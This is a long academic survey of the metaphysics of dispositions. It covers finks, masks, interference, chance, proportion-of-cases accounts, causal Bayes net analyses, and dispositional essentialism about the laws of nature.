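Another way out of Martin's circle is to define interference without mentioning the disposition that something interferes with. Gabriele Contessa proposed this in a blog post, *Dispositions and Interferences (Part I)* (2009), where he observed that every standard counterexample to the simple analysis involves some kind of interference. He published a full definition in 2013, which Turyn sets out. The part that covers masks and finks that remove a disposition is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that one or more conditions hold around a cup, such as the presence of packing. Slightly simplified, they interfere with its disposition to break when struck if:

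- the laws of nature allow the conditions not to hold;
- as things are, the cup would not break if struck;
- each condition would be enough to prevent the breaking without the others;
- if none of the conditions held, the cup would break if struck and would not break otherwise;
- their absence would not give the cup, or any part of it, a new intrinsic property.

None of these clauses uses the word "disposition". The last one keeps the definition of interference from applying too widely. A steel cup might break if it were made of thin glass, but its being steel does not interfere with any fragility, because a glass cup would have different intrinsic properties. Contessa gives a parallel treatment of mimics and of finks that add a disposition. An object then has a disposition if it would give the response and no such interferer is responsible, or if it would fail to give the response only because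 something is interfering.

The great advantage over getting specific is that we need to list only the interferers actually present, not every possible one. A reader of *Dispositions and Interferences (Part II)* (2009), in which Contessa tried out an early version, doubted this, asking whether a new interferer might turn up if we imagine away the packing. Contessa replied that if something already present would bring in the new interferer, that thing is itself an interferer, and we should imagine it away too. If striking the cup would bring in the new interferer, he doubted that the cup has the disposition. He was less sure about an interferer that would appear merely because the old ones were gone, but he found it hard to think of an example.

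Turyn's objections concern the definition's scope. Contessa meant it only for dispositions that never fail by chance, and he did not try to separate masks from finks. But even for these dispositions, the definition misses some masks. If bubble wrap turns certain shattering into certain chipping, the glass breaks either way, so under the definition the wrap does not interfere. A definition that allowed for degrees of breaking might fix this. Allowing for chance would be harder, because chance also causes problems for the conditional itself.

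### Glasses that might not break

Hájek thinks the literature on finks has overlooked much simpler counterexamples. One is an ordinary fragile glass, with no sorcerer or packing, that has a 90 per cent chance of breaking if struck. It might survive, so he says it is false that it *would* break. Another is a glass that would certainly break if struck anywhere except on one small strong spot. If a blow might land on the spot, it is again false that the glass would break if struck. Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" (from "might" and "finkish") if the thing has it but might not show it when the stimulus occurs. He argues that nearly all familiar dispositions are minkish.

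Lewis's analysis has the same problem. Suppose somebody strikes the first glass and, by luck, it survives with its structure intact. Because the glass didn't break, the blow and the structure were not a complete cause of its breaking, so the analysis implies that it was not disposed to break. But its survival was lucky only because it was fragile.

Some philosophers, following Robert Stalnaker, hold that either "it would break" or "it would not break" must be true of the unstruck glass, even if nobody can find out which. Hájek answers with the case of a glass that has survived being struck. We know what happened to this glass, and the conditional "if it were struck, it would break" is false.

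Adding "probably" to the conditional does not solve the problem of the strong spot. A blow there would have almost no chance of breaking the glass, so we can say only that if something struck the glass, its chance of breaking *might* be high, depending on where the blow landed, not that it *would* be high. Hájek also suspects that this analysis is circular, because on one leading theory, chances are themselves dispositions that come in degrees.

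Choi is willing to accept that a thing disposed to break when struck must break when struck. Hájek objects that hardly anything would then be fragile in a world with quantum chance. Turyn also uses chance to argue against making the conditions more specific. If the laws of nature are indeterministic, a glass might survive one fall and break in an exactly similar one, even if we specified the height of the fall, the hardness of the floor and every other detail.

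These cases seem to show that "would" is too strong. Gebharter and Fischer (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, require only that bringing about the stimulus makes the manifestation more probable in certain circumstances. That covers the lucky glass, which survived even though hitting it raised its chance of breaking. But hitting a brick with a sledgehammer also raises its chance of breaking, so an account of fragility needs a threshold for how large the increase must be, or for how easily the thing must break.

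### What becomes of a ceteris paribus law

On the conditional view, laws and dispositions need the same qualification, "if nothing interferes". A charged ball is disposed to move away from a like charge if it would do so when nothing interferes, and under the ceteris paribus law this is true of every charged body that is not in special circumstances of its own. Bird also thinks that finks and antidotes explain why many laws hold only ceteris paribus. Whether such a law has any content therefore depends on whether we can explain what "nothing interferes" means.

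If we explain it by getting specific, we face Lange's dilemma again, and the law is either false or trivial. Contessa's definition does better. It counts the clamp as an interferer because the balls would move apart without the clamp, and removing it would not change them intrinsically. The law then implies that if two like charges would not move apart, some removable condition is preventing them. This is not trivial, because the law would be false if the balls stayed still and there was no such condition.

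In *Necessitarianism and Dispositions*, Gozzano (2020) builds on Contessa's work and hopes to eliminate the hedge. He argues that something can prevent a manifestation only by acting on one of the properties involved in the stimulus or the manifestation. In his example, only a diamond can scratch a sapphire, so anything that protects a sapphire from scratches must keep a diamond from touching it. There may be endless ways to do that, but they all have to affect the same few properties. This narrows the hedge considerably, but to replace it scientists would need a complete account of the properties involved, which they rarely have outside physics.

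The engineer who designs the clamp still cannot work out directly how strong to make it from a conditional about what the balls would do without it. A defender of the conditional view can reply by specifying the response more precisely, instead of the stimulus. If the response is the electric force and not the motion, the conditional is true of both clamped and unclamped balls, and the engineer can get the number she needs from it. It is much less clear what the corresponding response would be in economics when a price freeze stops a rise in demand from raising prices.

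## The view that a disposition is a matter of how many cases, or of what is possible

A fragile glass with one strong spot is a counterexample to the claim that fragile things would break if struck, since a blow might land on that spot. Intuitively, though, the spot shouldn't matter if the glass would break when hit almost anywhere else. Some philosophers have built this intuition into their accounts of dispositions, on which fragility depends on how many of the ways of striking a glass would break it, or on how easily it can break.

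### A block with one weak spot

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), Manley and Wasserman argued that conditional analyses face five problems besides finks and masks. They called the main one the problem of Achilles' heels. A sturdy concrete block, for example, may survive heavy blows but have one weak spot. If it lands on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force, a chain reaction breaks it, yet nobody would call it fragile.

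Vetter explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011) why the block is a problem for more specific definitions. Suppose we define fragility by a precise stimulus, such as a fall from one metre, through air of a stated density, onto a surface of a stated hardness. If that fall would break the block, the definition counts the block as fragile. Adding "if nothing interferes" doesn't exclude the case, because the weak spot is part of the block and not an interference. Conversely, the glass with one strong spot could survive that fall and still be fragile. Requiring "ideal conditions" doesn't help either. Turyn recounts Manley and Wasserman's objection that even a sheet of paper would break if someone dropped it in conditions ideal for its breaking.

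The second problem, accidental closeness, is that a counterfactual's truth depends on the nearest situations, which may be unrepresentative. If the block happens to hang so that it would land on its weak corner, it is true that it would break if it fell. The third problem is that fragility comes in degrees, while a conditional is simply true or false. A champagne glass, for example, is more fragile than a tumbler. The fourth problem is that the standard for "fragile" shifts with context, and aircraft engineers may apply a stricter one than cooks do. Finally, some dispositions have no particular stimulus. A talkative person talks when happy or sad, alone or in company, so we have nothing to put after "if".

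### Counting over a thousand strikes

Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a C-case as a scenario specific enough to settle everything causally relevant to the manifestation.

Suppose that we consider 1,000 strikes, consisting of every combination of ten forces, ten points of impact and ten surroundings. In one of the ten surroundings, packing protects the object completely. Three objects might then compare as follows:

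- A champagne glass breaks under the eight strongest forces, at nine of the ten points, whenever there is no packing. That makes 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 cases.
- A tumbler breaks only under the five strongest forces, but at every point, which makes 5 × 10 × 9 = 450 cases.
- The concrete block breaks under one force at one point, which makes 1 × 1 × 9 = 9 cases.

The glass is more fragile than the tumbler because it breaks in more cases. If the context requires an object to break in at least 400 cases to count as fragile, both qualify, and if it requires 600, only the glass does. The block does not count as fragile at either threshold. The glass's strong spot prevents it from breaking in only a few dozen cases.

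Suppose someone packs the champagne glass. It would no longer break if struck, but its score is still 648, because we count the same 1,000 strikes and give no special weight to its actual surroundings. Lewis's sorcerer likewise makes no difference, since he is absent from most of the cases. The styrofoam dish is not fragile, because it ends up in pieces only in the few cases where the Hater is within earshot. The clamped balls are disposed to move apart because there are plenty of cases without a clamp.

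This seems a clear improvement on a single conditional, but Vetter found that chance still causes trouble. Suppose a plate has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in each of the 1,000 cases. If Hájek is right about chance, there is no case in which it *would* break, so its score is zero. Manley and Wasserman considered counting the cases in which it would *probably* break, but this requires two thresholds, one for how probable the breaking must be and another for how many such cases there must be. Vetter prefers to treat each case as a complete possible history of the world, with the object and the time marked. The plate breaks in about 99 per cent of these histories and survives in the rest.

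### Infinite sets, weights and thresholds

We could count the cases easily because we had chosen a finite list. Real forces vary continuously, so infinitely many possible strikes would break the glass and infinitely many would not, and in the usual mathematical sense the two sets can be equally large. Manley and Wasserman replied that we can sometimes compare infinite sets in another way. A point picked at random on a line from 1 metre to 100 metres is much more likely to fall between 2 and 100 than between 1 and 2, even though both stretches contain infinitely many points. They hoped physics might supply a similar measure for C-cases, but were doubtful.

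Even when falls differ only in height, the proportion in which a glass breaks depends on how we measure them, and the idea of fragility doesn't determine which measure to use. Suppose that a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than 25 centimetres, and consider falls of up to a metre. If we measure the falls by height, the glass breaks in 75 per cent of them. But landing speed grows with the square root of height, so a glass that falls from 25 centimetres lands at half the speed of one that falls from a metre. If we measure the same falls by landing speed, the glass breaks in 50 per cent of them.

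We also have to decide how much each case counts. Suppose a vase breaks under all ten forces but at only six of the ten points. It then breaks in 10 × 6 × 9 = 540 cases, so by a simple count it is less fragile than the champagne glass. But in most kitchens, light taps are far more common than heavy blows. If each of the two lightest forces counts ten times as much as each other force, the vase breaks in 54 per cent of the weighted cases and the glass in only 23 per cent, which makes the vase more fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a case's closeness to actuality and the context of the conversation are both supposed to affect its weight, which makes the proportions very hard to determine.

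Vetter's own objection is to the word "suitable". A typical fragile thing might break in 70 per cent of the cases in which it is dropped, but Manley and Wasserman accept that a man is disposed to become violent in the evening if he would do so on a third of evenings. If a disposition has no stimulus, the cases include every situation, and the proportion may be below 1 per cent. A "suitable" proportion can therefore be almost anything between none and all, so context has to set the figure, and the analysis doesn't explain how.

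### Vetter's argument from the variety of stimuli

In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter proposes removing the stimulus from the account of what a disposition is. She argues that fragility is just the disposition to break, and that a thing has it if it *can* break easily. The Oxford English Dictionary supports her to some extent, since it defines "soluble" as "capable of being melted or dissolved", with no conditional.

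In *Multi-track dispositions* (2013), Vetter bases her main argument on the variety of things that can break a fragile object. A glass may break when a spoon hits it or a soprano sings at it, an old parchment when somebody merely touches it, and an old chair when it is moved to a room at a different temperature. For one conditional to capture fragility, it must be true of every fragile thing when nothing interferes, and its stimulus must be present whenever a thing manifests its fragility. "It would break if a hammer hit it" may pass the first test, but it fails the second because a soprano's singing can break a glass without a hammer. We could instead group all the stimuli as "stress", but then the conditional may be false of a fragile vase, because the nearest possible case in which it is stressed might be one where it is moved to a cooler room, which it would survive.

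The same difficulty arises when striking is the only stimulus. Vetter describes a vase called Ming that breaks under a force of 5 newtons or more. Suppose that objects count as fragile in this context if the smallest force that breaks them is between 0.1 and 10 newtons. "It would break if struck with at least 0.1 newtons" is false of Ming, which survives a blow of 2 newtons. "It would break if struck with at least 10 newtons" is true of every fragile object, but on this analysis, Ming's breaking under 8 newtons wouldn't count as a manifestation of its fragility. A threshold of 5 newtons suits Ming but fails for vases that are slightly more or less delicate. Vetter concludes that any disposition whose stimulus comes in amounts needs infinitely many conditionals.

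Manley and Wasserman associate a disposition with many conditionals, but Vetter thinks that this makes an ordinary property needlessly complicated. It also seems to treat the wrong dispositions in physics as basic. The dispositions that fit a single conditional are extremely specific, such as an electron's disposition to repel another electron at a distance of exactly 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. If these were basic, it would be puzzling that they all conform to one formula, Coulomb's law. Vetter holds that charge, the general disposition, is more fundamental.

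Choi objects in *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* (2025) that this discussion never settles when two apparently unrelated dispositions are parts, or "tracks", of a single one. We could say that the glass has one disposition to break when a spoon hits it and another to break when a soprano sings, and that "fragile" is a loose word for both. Each disposition might then need fewer conditionals. This is a serious gap in the argument from different kinds of stimulus, but it seems less damaging to the argument from different amounts, because it would be odd to say that Ming has one disposition to break under 6 newtons and an unrelated one to break under 7.

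### How easily a thing can break

Almost anything can break, including a steel bridge, so Vetter has to explain what "easily" means. A thing might count as easily breakable if it breaks in some situation close to a normal one. The concrete block is a counterexample, because the fall that breaks it may be normal. Vetter therefore counts cases too. She keeps the object's intrinsic make-up fixed and varies its surroundings as widely as possible, so packing a glass does not make it less fragile.

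Her cases include all the situations in which nobody touches the glass. Suppose our 1,000 strikes belong to a list of 100,000 situations, and the glass sits in a cupboard in the rest. It then breaks in about 0.65 per cent of the cases and the block in 0.009 per cent. That is enough for the glass to count as fragile, since "fragile" requires breaking in only a few cases. "Breakable" requires just one, so even the block is breakable.

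Vetter would avoid comparing infinite sets by using a finite sample with the greatest possible variety of circumstances. She imagines that Ann loses her temper whenever anyone shouts at her and never otherwise, whereas Betty sometimes loses hers when people shout, stare, ask her to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry equally often, Betty seems more irascible, because more kinds of situation can anger her. This explains why variety matters, but someone must still decide what counts as a different kind of situation, and that decision can change the ranking, as the weights did.

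Other objections are that the view leaves out the stimulus. Claustrophobia and a fear of heights are different dispositions with the same manifestation, anxiety. Vetter replies that claustrophobia has a more complex manifestation, which is being made anxious by an enclosed space. This answers the objection but brings the stimulus back as part of the manifestation. Manley and Wasserman also objected in 2011 that an atom isn't disposed to remain stable just because it would do so in a fair number of cases. Vetter answers that stability, like sturdiness, is the absence of a disposition to change. A sturdy thing remains whole in nearly all cases because it is not fragile.

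### Possibility built from potentialities

The accounts so far explain dispositions by possible cases, whereas Vetter's 2015 theory of possibility explains what is possible by what things are disposed to do. She calls dispositions, however slight, "potentialities". Potentialities can be iterated. A child who cannot play the violin but could learn has a potentiality to acquire the potentiality to play. On this theory, it is possible that p if and only if something has, had or will have an iterated potentiality for p to be the case. It is necessary that p if and only if nothing ever has an iterated potentiality for p not to be the case.

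The theory is attractive because it locates possibilities in particular objects. A vase can break because of what the vase is like, and we don't need to consult whole possible worlds. But Vetter and Busse, in *Modal dispositionalism and necessary perfect masks*, show that this feature can lead to a contradiction. They imagine a mask that blocks a disposition completely and could never be absent. Suppose that a woman has a potentiality to sing, and let q be the statement that the mask is present:

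1. The woman has a potentiality to sing, so by the definition it is possible that she sings.
2. Nothing has an iterated potentiality for her to sing while q is true, so necessarily she does not sing while q is true.
3. Nothing has an iterated potentiality for q to be false, so q is necessarily true.

It follows from the second and third claims that she necessarily does not sing, which contradicts the first.

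One candidate for such a mask is a necessarily existing, all-powerful God who always ensures the best course of events, and so would prevent her from singing if it would spoil that course. Determinism gives a more worrying example. Suppose the first state of the universe and the laws of nature together settle that she never sings. Some philosophers who believe in powers hold that the laws could not have been different. The first state may also be necessary on Vetter's theory, because a potentiality has to exist before its manifestation, and nothing existed before the first state.

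Vetter and Busse consider three replies. We could say that a potentiality makes something possible only if no necessary mask blocks it. But suppose that the woman has a potentiality to sing, which such a mask blocks, and none to fly. Since no mask blocks flying, the revised definition seems to imply that it is possible that she sings or flies, even though neither her singing nor her flying is possible. We could instead deny that she has the potentiality to sing, but then whether anyone has a potentiality depends on what the rest of the universe contains. Or we could say that her potentiality rules out the mask, but then one person's ability to sing prevents a combination of laws and first state from being necessary. They call this last reply bizarre-looking and leave the problem open.

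The problem threatens the theory of possibility more than the account of fragility. Ordinary masks, such as the packing around a glass, do not raise the problem, because someone can always remove them.

### A disposition as a cause that raises a probability

Gebharter and Fischer keep the stimulus but don't count cases. They use causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, together with probabilities that show how strong the effects are. Things of a given type are disposed to give response y to stimulus x if an accurate model contains some context c in which

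P(y | do(x, c)) > P(y | do(c)).

The left side is the probability of the response when an experimenter produces both the stimulus and the context, and the right side is its probability when she produces only the context. If there are several stimulus conditions, each must contribute to the increase.

The word "do" marks the difference between producing a condition and observing it. If people mostly pack the glasses they expect to drop, a survey of dropped glasses will make dropping look safer than it is. An experimenter who decides which glasses to pack and drop avoids this problem.

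Suppose that people drop one in a hundred unpacked glasses, that 90 per cent of those dropped break, and that undropped glasses never break. In the unpacked context, the probability of breaking given a drop is 0.9, and the overall probability of breaking is 0.009. In the packed context, both probabilities are zero if packing works perfectly. Dropping has to raise the probability of breaking in only one context, so glasses are disposed to break when dropped, whether or not they are packed. Packing is a mask because it cancels the influence of dropping on breaking in some contexts.

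Because Gebharter and Fischer treat finks as masks, they conclude that Martin's dead wire was disposed to conduct all along, but could show it only with the device switched on. This obscures the difference between Winifred, whose antibodies destroyed the poison, and Thor, who survived with the poison still active inside him. They also accept that the styrofoam dish is disposed to break when struck, because the blow causes the breaking by way of the Hater. But their account doesn't count a concrete block as disposed to break when dropped if it breaks only because somebody smashes it with a sledgehammer just as it lands, since the drop doesn't help cause the breaking.

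The block with the weak spot passes their test, since a context can specify the corner and angle at which it breaks. They allow dispositions to come in degrees, measured by the probability of the manifestation, so they could reply that the block is disposed to break only to a tiny degree. But that probability depends on the context, so comparing two objects again requires choosing contexts and weights.

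Their account also concerns types of thing, such as glasses of a certain kind, rather than individual glasses. Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, similarly base an object's disposition on a causal relation between its natural kind and the manifestation. Friend and Kimpton-Nye instead treat fragility itself as a variable in a causal model. In their simplest equation, breaking equals fragility multiplied by stress, where each variable is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

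Gebharter and Fischer's approach is practical because researchers don't need a list of every possible mask to use it. They can establish that sugar is disposed to dissolve in water by finding one context in which putting it in water raises its chance of dissolving. They can then shrink-wrap the sugar and repeat the experiment to learn what the wrapping changes.

### What a law would imply about the next case

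On the proportion view, the law about like charges means that charged bodies would move apart in a suitable proportion of cases. This allows for clamps, and the law still has content once we have fixed the cases, their weights and the threshold. But we can use the proportion to predict the next case only if that case is like a random draw from those we counted. The champagne glass scored 648 in 1,000, so a strike drawn at random from our list has a 65 per cent chance of breaking it. Somebody who knows that the glass is in its packing should still expect it to survive. And an opponent who can choose the case can break the concrete block at the first attempt, even though the block scored only 9.

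Vetter agrees that possibility is too weak for laws of physics, which state what things must do. She suggests that properties such as charge involve a stronger kind of modality than everyday dispositions, so her account of fragility does not extend to Coulomb's law. If we know that a glass can easily break, we have good reason to handle it carefully, but we can't infer from this whether the next fall will break it.

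On Gebharter and Fischer's account, a law could assert that a cause raises the probability of an effect in at least one context. This fits the economic case that was difficult for the conditional view. A rise in demand can raise prices where sellers are free to set them, and a price freeze masks that influence without making the law false. The law alone is not enough for a numerical forecast, because it is true as long as the cause raises the probability in some context, but researchers can make a forecast if they have measured the effect in the context they are forecasting. A government that has studied only free markets would still have to find out how much a rise in demand affects prices under partial controls.

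## The view that laws follow from the essences of powers

Dispositional essentialists hold that some or all fundamental properties are by nature dispositions, and that laws of nature follow from what those properties are. They think this explains why like charges must repel each other. On their view, charge is the power to repel like charges and attract unlike ones, so nothing else has to make charged things obey Coulomb's law.

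### What makes an electron an electron

In *Dispositional essentialism*, Ellis and Lierse (1994) contrast their view with one they trace to Hume. On the Humean view, a thing's properties only characterise it, and the laws of nature, which could have been different, determine what it does. Philosophers call such properties *categorical*, and shape is the standard example. If all properties were categorical, something with exactly an electron's properties could attract other electrons in a world with different laws.

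Ellis and Lierse reply that such a thing would not be an electron, because what makes a particle an electron is how it is disposed to interact with fields and other particles. Their main argument is that, with few exceptions, the most fundamental properties physicists know of are powers to do things, and there is no evidence of categorical properties underneath them. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because physicists can detect a property only through its effects and so would probably describe even a categorical property by what it does.

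Essentialists disagree about how far the view extends. Bird thinks all fundamental properties are dispositions, while Ellis and Lierse think spatial relations and structures are equally fundamental but aren't dispositions. Ellis and Lierse also don't apply the view to every disposition that has a name. Vases, ecosystems and personalities can all be fragile, but they share no intrinsic property that makes them so. People group them together because they all need careful handling. Fragility, unlike charge, therefore can't be the source of a law of nature.

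On this view, the laws could not have been different. If like charges repel because of what charge is, they repel in every possible world that contains charge. A world where similar particles attract each other would contain some other property. Many people find this hard to believe, but Bird thinks our sense that the laws could have been otherwise is misleading.

### Why a regularity may not be enough

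In *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws*, Bird (2005) compares two true generalisations. No sphere of gold has a mass of ten tonnes or more, and neither does any lasting sphere of uranium-235. The first seems to be an accident. A ten-tonne gold sphere would be only about a metre across, and nothing about gold prevents anyone from making one. But a ten-tonne sphere of uranium-235 would undergo a chain reaction and explode. A philosopher who thinks that laws are just regularities has to find something else that distinguishes the two cases. The essentialist says that the uranium generalisation, unlike the gold one, follows from what the substance is by nature disposed to do.

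Vetter (2012), in *Dispositional Essentialism and the Laws of Nature*, recounts that Bird also argues that a mere regularity can't explain its own instances. Suppose we ask why two balls with like charges repelled each other. If the law is only the fact that all like charges do so, it consists of this case and all the others. The other cases have no bearing on this pair, and this case can't explain itself. The argument assumes that laws must explain their instances by being something more than those instances, which a Humean can deny.

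David Armstrong tried to supply the extra ingredient without giving charge a nature of its own. He held that a law is a relation of necessitation between two properties. If this relation holds between being F and being G, then all Fs are Gs, but the relation might not have held. Bird asks why the relation guarantees the regularity. If it does so by its nature, then at least one property, the necessitating relation itself, is not categorical after all. If not, Armstrong has only stipulated that the relation guarantees the regularity.

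Vetter grants every step of this argument but thinks it proves less than Bird needs. Armstrong can concede that his one special relation has an essence and still deny that charge or mass has one. He might even prefer to confine all the necessity to that relation. Bird's case therefore depends mainly on whether powers can explain the laws.

Essentialists also claim to better explain why laws support counterfactuals. We assume that Coulomb's law would still have held if one of the balls had carried twice the charge, but we don't assume that accidental regularities would hold under similar changes. Essentialists complain that Lewis, who regarded laws as part of the best summary of what happens, stipulated this difference rather than explaining it. Lange (2004) argues that the essentialists' own account has the same problem.

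### Bird's derivation

Bird derives a law from the nature of a property in four steps. Let P be a fundamental property, S a stimulus and M a manifestation.

1. Anything that has P is, by the nature of P, disposed to M when S.
2. Anything that is disposed to M when S would M if S were the case.
3. So anything that has P would M if S were the case.
4. So anything that has P, and for which S is the case, does M.

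The fourth step has the form of a law and mentions neither dispositions nor what would happen. For example, let P be a positive charge of one microcoulomb on a light ball, let S be the presence of an equal charge 10 centimetres away, and let M be moving away from that charge. The conclusion is that every such ball with such a neighbour moves away. If the first two steps are necessary truths, the conclusion is too. Bird also uses the derivation to tell laws from accidents, counting a regularity as a law only if it follows from the nature of some property.

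The second step is the "only if" half of the simple conditional analysis, and the clamped balls and Martin's live wire are counterexamples to it. The third and fourth steps depend on the second, so the derivation doesn't establish the law.

Bird repairs the second step by adding a condition. Anything disposed to M when S is the case would M if S were the case *and no finks or masks were present*. The conclusion then becomes the ceteris paribus law that, when no finks or masks are present, anything that has P and for which S is the case does M.

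He argues that this is an advantage, because many actual laws have exceptions. Planets travel in ellipses around the Sun, but the pull of another planet can disturb their orbits. Arsenic makes people ill, but not if they have taken an antidote or built up a tolerance through small doses. In each case, the exceptions come from the same kinds of interference that refuted the simple conditional analysis. If that analysis had been true, the derivation would have produced only exceptionless laws, and the existence of ceteris paribus laws would have counted against essentialism.

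The match is impressive, but it supports essentialism only against views on which laws should have no exceptions. Anyone who reads laws as claims about dispositions will expect the same exceptions, whether or not they think dispositions are fundamental. Bird's explanation also doesn't cover every ceteris paribus law. He sets aside laws whose condition holds a quantity constant instead of excluding an interferer, such as the law that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume if its temperature stays the same.

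### Whether anything can fink a fundamental power

All these examples involve large objects with complicated internal structures. Bird asks whether interferers also exist at the most fundamental level, where a disposition has no causal basis. If they don't, the fundamental laws have no exceptions, and ceteris paribus laws occur only at higher levels.

An ordinary fink removes a disposition's causal basis. A fundamental property has no such basis, but an interferer might still remove the property directly. For example, a physical interaction can change an electron's spin from up to down, and if spin is fundamental, the interaction does this without changing any deeper property.

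Bird therefore needs another argument. A fink can succeed only if there is a delay between the stimulus and the manifestation, and the disposition must last through that delay for the manifestation to occur. Suppose the stimulus arrives at noon and the manifestation follows one second later, provided the disposition is still there. In a vase, cracks spread during that second. A fundamental disposition has no such inner process, so its state is the same after half a second as after a full second. Nothing could then explain why the manifestation occurs after one second rather than half a second. Bird concludes that the manifestation must be immediate or, if time is discrete, must occur at the next moment, which leaves a fink no time to act.

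Corry finds this argument entirely convincing, but it seems to overlook chance. A muon, a heavier relative of the electron with no known internal parts, decays after about two millionths of a second on average. Its chance of decaying in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has existed, so the delay occurs without any internal process timing it. This is not a case of finking, because a muon needs no stimulus to decay. But it suggests that a stimulus could trigger a fundamental disposition that shows itself only after a random delay, which could give a fink time to act.

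### Whether masks are rare at the bottom

This argument doesn't rule out masks, because a mask can be in place long before the stimulus arrives. Bird's case against fundamental masks is weaker, and he does not regard it as conclusive. He reconsiders including the absence of masks in the stimulus. He rejected this for ordinary poisons because the mechanisms by which they kill are varied and complex, but neither reason applies to a fundamental disposition, which has no underlying mechanism.

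A fundamental disposition could still work through a chain of events at its own level. Bird compares this to a row of 100 dominoes. The first domino is disposed to bring down the last, and someone can mask that disposition by removing the 29th. But we can instead say that each of the first 99 dominoes is disposed to knock over the next, and removing a domino from the middle masks none of these 99 dispositions. Bird expects fundamental science to break down such a chain in the same way, into steps that nothing can mask.

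The comparison still allows a disposition to be masked directly, as when a finger held against the 30th domino stops the 29th from knocking it over. Some further condition might similarly stop a fundamental disposition from producing its effect, without interrupting any chain. Bird grants that this could happen but expects such conditions to be few. If so, we could include their absence in the stimulus without making the disposition look contrived. He is encouraged that physicists have needed fewer and fewer fundamental properties and forces over time.

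### Corry's dilemma

Corry argues that essentialism depends on Bird being right about this. If masks nearly always kept a fundamental disposition from manifesting, we would have little reason to believe that it exists, and it could not be the source of the regularities that scientists observe. The essentialist therefore needs fundamental laws with few or no exceptions. Corry asks what those laws are about, and he finds a serious problem with each of the two possible answers.

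Suppose first that they are about observable events, such as the motions of charged particles. Like charges very often fail to move apart. A child can push two charged polystyrene balls together, and the strong nuclear force holds protons together in an atomic nucleus. Cartwright describes an arrangement in which the electric force between two like charges brings them closer together. If a third charge is near two electrons, none of the three moves as Coulomb's law for a pair would predict. Nobody can shield an experiment from gravity, so even the best laboratory produces the pure effect only approximately. So if the manifestation of charge is motion, something masks it almost everywhere.

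The essentialist could reply that a laboratory removes the masks and so reveals what charge does. Corry answers that the essentialist must still explain why the result is useful outside the laboratory. If electrons there behave as they do because of some other disposition, or none, we learn nothing about them from the experiment. If the same disposition is at work, it must manifest sometimes as motion apart, sometimes as motion together and sometimes as no motion. Corry sees little reason to call these manifestations of one disposition, or to expect that knowing one of its effects will help us predict the others.

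This last step seems too quick. The motions vary, but they follow a rule, which the engineer who designs the clamp uses whenever she adds up the forces on a ball. The rule concerns forces as well as motions, however, and this leads to the other answer.

Suppose, then, that the laws are about *component forces*, the separate pushes and pulls that combine to give the total force on a thing. The electric force between our two balls is 0.9 newtons whether or not anyone clamps them and whatever other charges are nearby. If this force is the manifestation of charge, nothing masks it, and Coulomb's law has no exceptions. This also explains why physicists can study a pair of particles in isolation and apply the result when other particles are present.

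But we also need to know what forces do. Under Newton's second law, a total force F gives a mass m an acceleration of F/m. If each component force is a disposition to produce an acceleration, the original problem returns. A force of 0.9 newtons on a ten-gram ball would be a disposition to accelerate it at 90 metres per second squared, and the clamp masks that disposition.

Bird suggested in unpublished work that a force is instead a disposition to *change* a thing's acceleration by F/m. If the electric force acts first, it changes the ball's acceleration from 0 to 90. When the clamp then pushes back, it changes the acceleration from 90 to 0. Each force has produced its effect, so neither has masked the other. Corry accepts this for forces that begin one after another. But if both begin at the same moment, the acceleration stays at zero and neither force produces its characteristic change.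 He thinks this is the usual case, because nearly all the forces on a moving particle change from one instant to the next.

An essentialist could say that each force contributes 90 metres per second squared in its own direction, and that the contributions cancel. But a contributed acceleration is no more observable than a component force, and we would again need a law for how the contributions combine. Corry expects this to happen with any new ingredient the essentialist adds.

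The essentialist might do better to deny that the rule for adding forces comes from a power. Ellis and Lierse already make exceptions for some very general laws, such as the conservation of energy, which they think belong to the nature of our kind of world and not to that of any particular kind of thing in it. The rule for adding forces could be another such law. That would answer Corry's objection, but powers would then explain only some of the laws. Corry says that he has no conclusive argument, finds essentialism attractive and hopes that some version of the component-force approach will work.

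### One law or infinitely many

Vetter argues that Bird's derivation does not produce Coulomb's law even without interferers. The derivation needs one stimulus and one manifestation, so it gives a separate law for every distance and every pair of charges rather than the single formula they all fit.

Bird holds that the specific dispositions are fundamental and that the general disposition is just all of them together. Vetter objects using Bird's own argument that a regularity can't explain its instances because it is nothing more than those instances. By the same reasoning, if charge is nothing more than a collection of specific dispositions, it can't explain why every one of them obeys an inverse-square rule. She thinks Bird's rivals handle this pattern better. A regularity theorist can treat it as one more regularity, and Armstrong can add a further relation of necessitation between the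 specific laws.

To fix this, Vetter suggests treating the general disposition as fundamental, with the formula as part of its nature. The force would then vary with the charges and the distance, so we could no longer separate the disposition into one stimulus and one manifestation, and the first two steps of the derivation would need rewriting. She is optimistic that they can be rewritten, but this would require a new account of what a disposition is.

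### Schrenk's charge of inconsistency

Schrenk finds a conflict between two of Bird's claims. In 1998, arguing against Lewis, Bird held that something can always interrupt the process that leads from a stimulus to a manifestation. In his 2007 book *Nature's Metaphysics*, he wrote that a power that receives its stimulus necessarily produces its manifestation. Schrenk points out that the second claim is stronger than the conditional Bird had rejected. If it is false that a live wire *would* conduct when touched, because a fink might disconnect it, then it can't be true that it *must* conduct when touched.

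Bird can reply that his 2007 claim concerns only fundamental powers, which have no finks. But he concedes that these powers might have masks, so the reply is incomplete. Ellis allowed for masks in 2001 by adding that a power must produce its effect unless something masks it.

Schrenk offers essentialists a similar repair: necessarily, if a thing has the disposition and receives the stimulus, and nothing interferes, it shows the manifestation. In a conditional analysis, the condition that nothing interferes would bring back the circularity Martin identified. But the essentialist regards the disposition as a real property that no definition could replace. She isn't trying to define it, so the circularity isn't a problem for her. Schrenk compares her claim to one of Carnap's reduction sentences, because further statements could describe what the disposition does when conditions are less than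 ideal.

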